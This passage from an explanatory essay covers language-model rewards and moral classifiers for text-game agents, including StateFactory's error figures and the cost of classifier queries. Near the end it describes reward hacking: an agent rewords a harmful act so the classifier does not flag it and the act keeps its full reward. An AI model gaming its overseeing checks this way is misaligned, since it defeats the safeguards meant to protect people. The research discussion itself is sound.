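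In the vase room, the goal "reach the door and keep the vase whole" would become a robot whose location is the door and a vase whose condition is whole. If the robot is at the door but the vase is broken, the robot's part scores 1. If the similarity of "whole" and "broken" is 0.2, the reward is (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, compared with 1 for an intact vase. Nobody has to program a vase feature, but the result depends on the numbers that represent the two words, which may be similar because opposites often occur in similar sentences.

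Shen and colleagues tested the method on 2,454 runs from five kinds of text environment, including household chores, science experiments and online shopping. They measured the error as √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between predicted and true progress. The error is 0 when the two are perfectly correlated and about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated.

| Reward model | Average error |
|---|---|
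| Trained on household chores only | 0.476 |
| Language model asked directly for a score | 0.322 |
| StateFactory | 0.297 |
| Trained on all five kinds of environment | 0.282 |

The model trained on household chores had an error of 0.212 on chores and between 0.414 and 0.618 in the other environments. On average, models trained in one kind of environment had errors 138 per cent higher in the others. StateFactory did nearly as well as a model trained on all five environments, without training on any of them. This is the most convincing test of generality here because the tasks differ so much. Using StateFactory's rewards to rank its options also raised an agent's completion rate on the household tasks from 34 to 56 per cent.

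However, the rewards measure progress towards a stated goal, not human values. StateFactory avoids programming a feature for each object, but somebody still has to specify in the goal which objects matter. A moral classifier could perhaps supply that information, though the experiments did not include this combination.

### Who writes the description

Text games suit these methods because an author has already described every scene. A household robot has only camera images and sensor readings, and somebody has to build a way to turn these into sentences. Even one of StateFactory's environments, a block-stacking puzzle, needed a translator from logical symbols into English.

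Such a translator can leave things out. If its text never mentions the vase, even a perfect moral classifier cannot protect the vase, just as no weights could when the feature list lacked it. Text makes such an omission easier to fix, since adding a sentence about the vase takes less work than programming a feature and learning its weight. A program that captions camera images could describe far more than a designer would list, but it would still have to mention the vase when the robot approaches it.

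The three descriptions in the superhero world showed that the choice of words matters as well as the choice of facts. One way to reduce this effect is to convert sentences into objects and attributes. When Shen and colleagues compared raw descriptions with the goal, the average error was 0.57. It fell to 0.43 with summaries of the relevant facts, and to 0.30 with separate attributes. These figures concern task progress, and moral verdicts may depend on distinctions in wording that a list of attributes removes. For example, "he borrowed the car" and "he took the car" could both become the same change of location.

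### The price of a verdict and the search for mistakes

Each verdict requires running a language model. An agent that considers twenty actions at each step needs twenty verdicts per step, and reinforcement learning may take millions of steps. Mujtaba and colleagues kept the computation manageable by using a small model for their classifiers. Blair and colleagues need only one verdict per run, but with runs of thirty steps, ten million steps of training would still require about 333,000 queries with a long prompt. They suggest using the language model to train a reward model that takes less computation and would then rate most of the runs. StateFactory uses a language model to update its lists of objects and goals after every action, and it worked best when that model reasoned at some length before answering, which takes more computation.

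Larger models should make fewer mistakes than RoBERTa did in 2021, but an agent trained against a classifier can gain reward by exploiting the mistakes that remain. The Jiminy Cricket agent can do this because it can phrase the same act in several ways. If the classifier flags "kill the guard" but not "swing the axe at the guard", the second command keeps its full Q-value, and training will lead the agent to use it. Reward models that learn from comparisons have the same weakness, as the useless firefighter policies showed.

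Steering an agent after training reduces this risk. The agent in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* was trained only on the game's points, so it had no opportunity to adapt to the classifier's errors. Steering lowers the agent's score, however, and the protection ends if somebody uses the same classifier as a reward in the next round of training.
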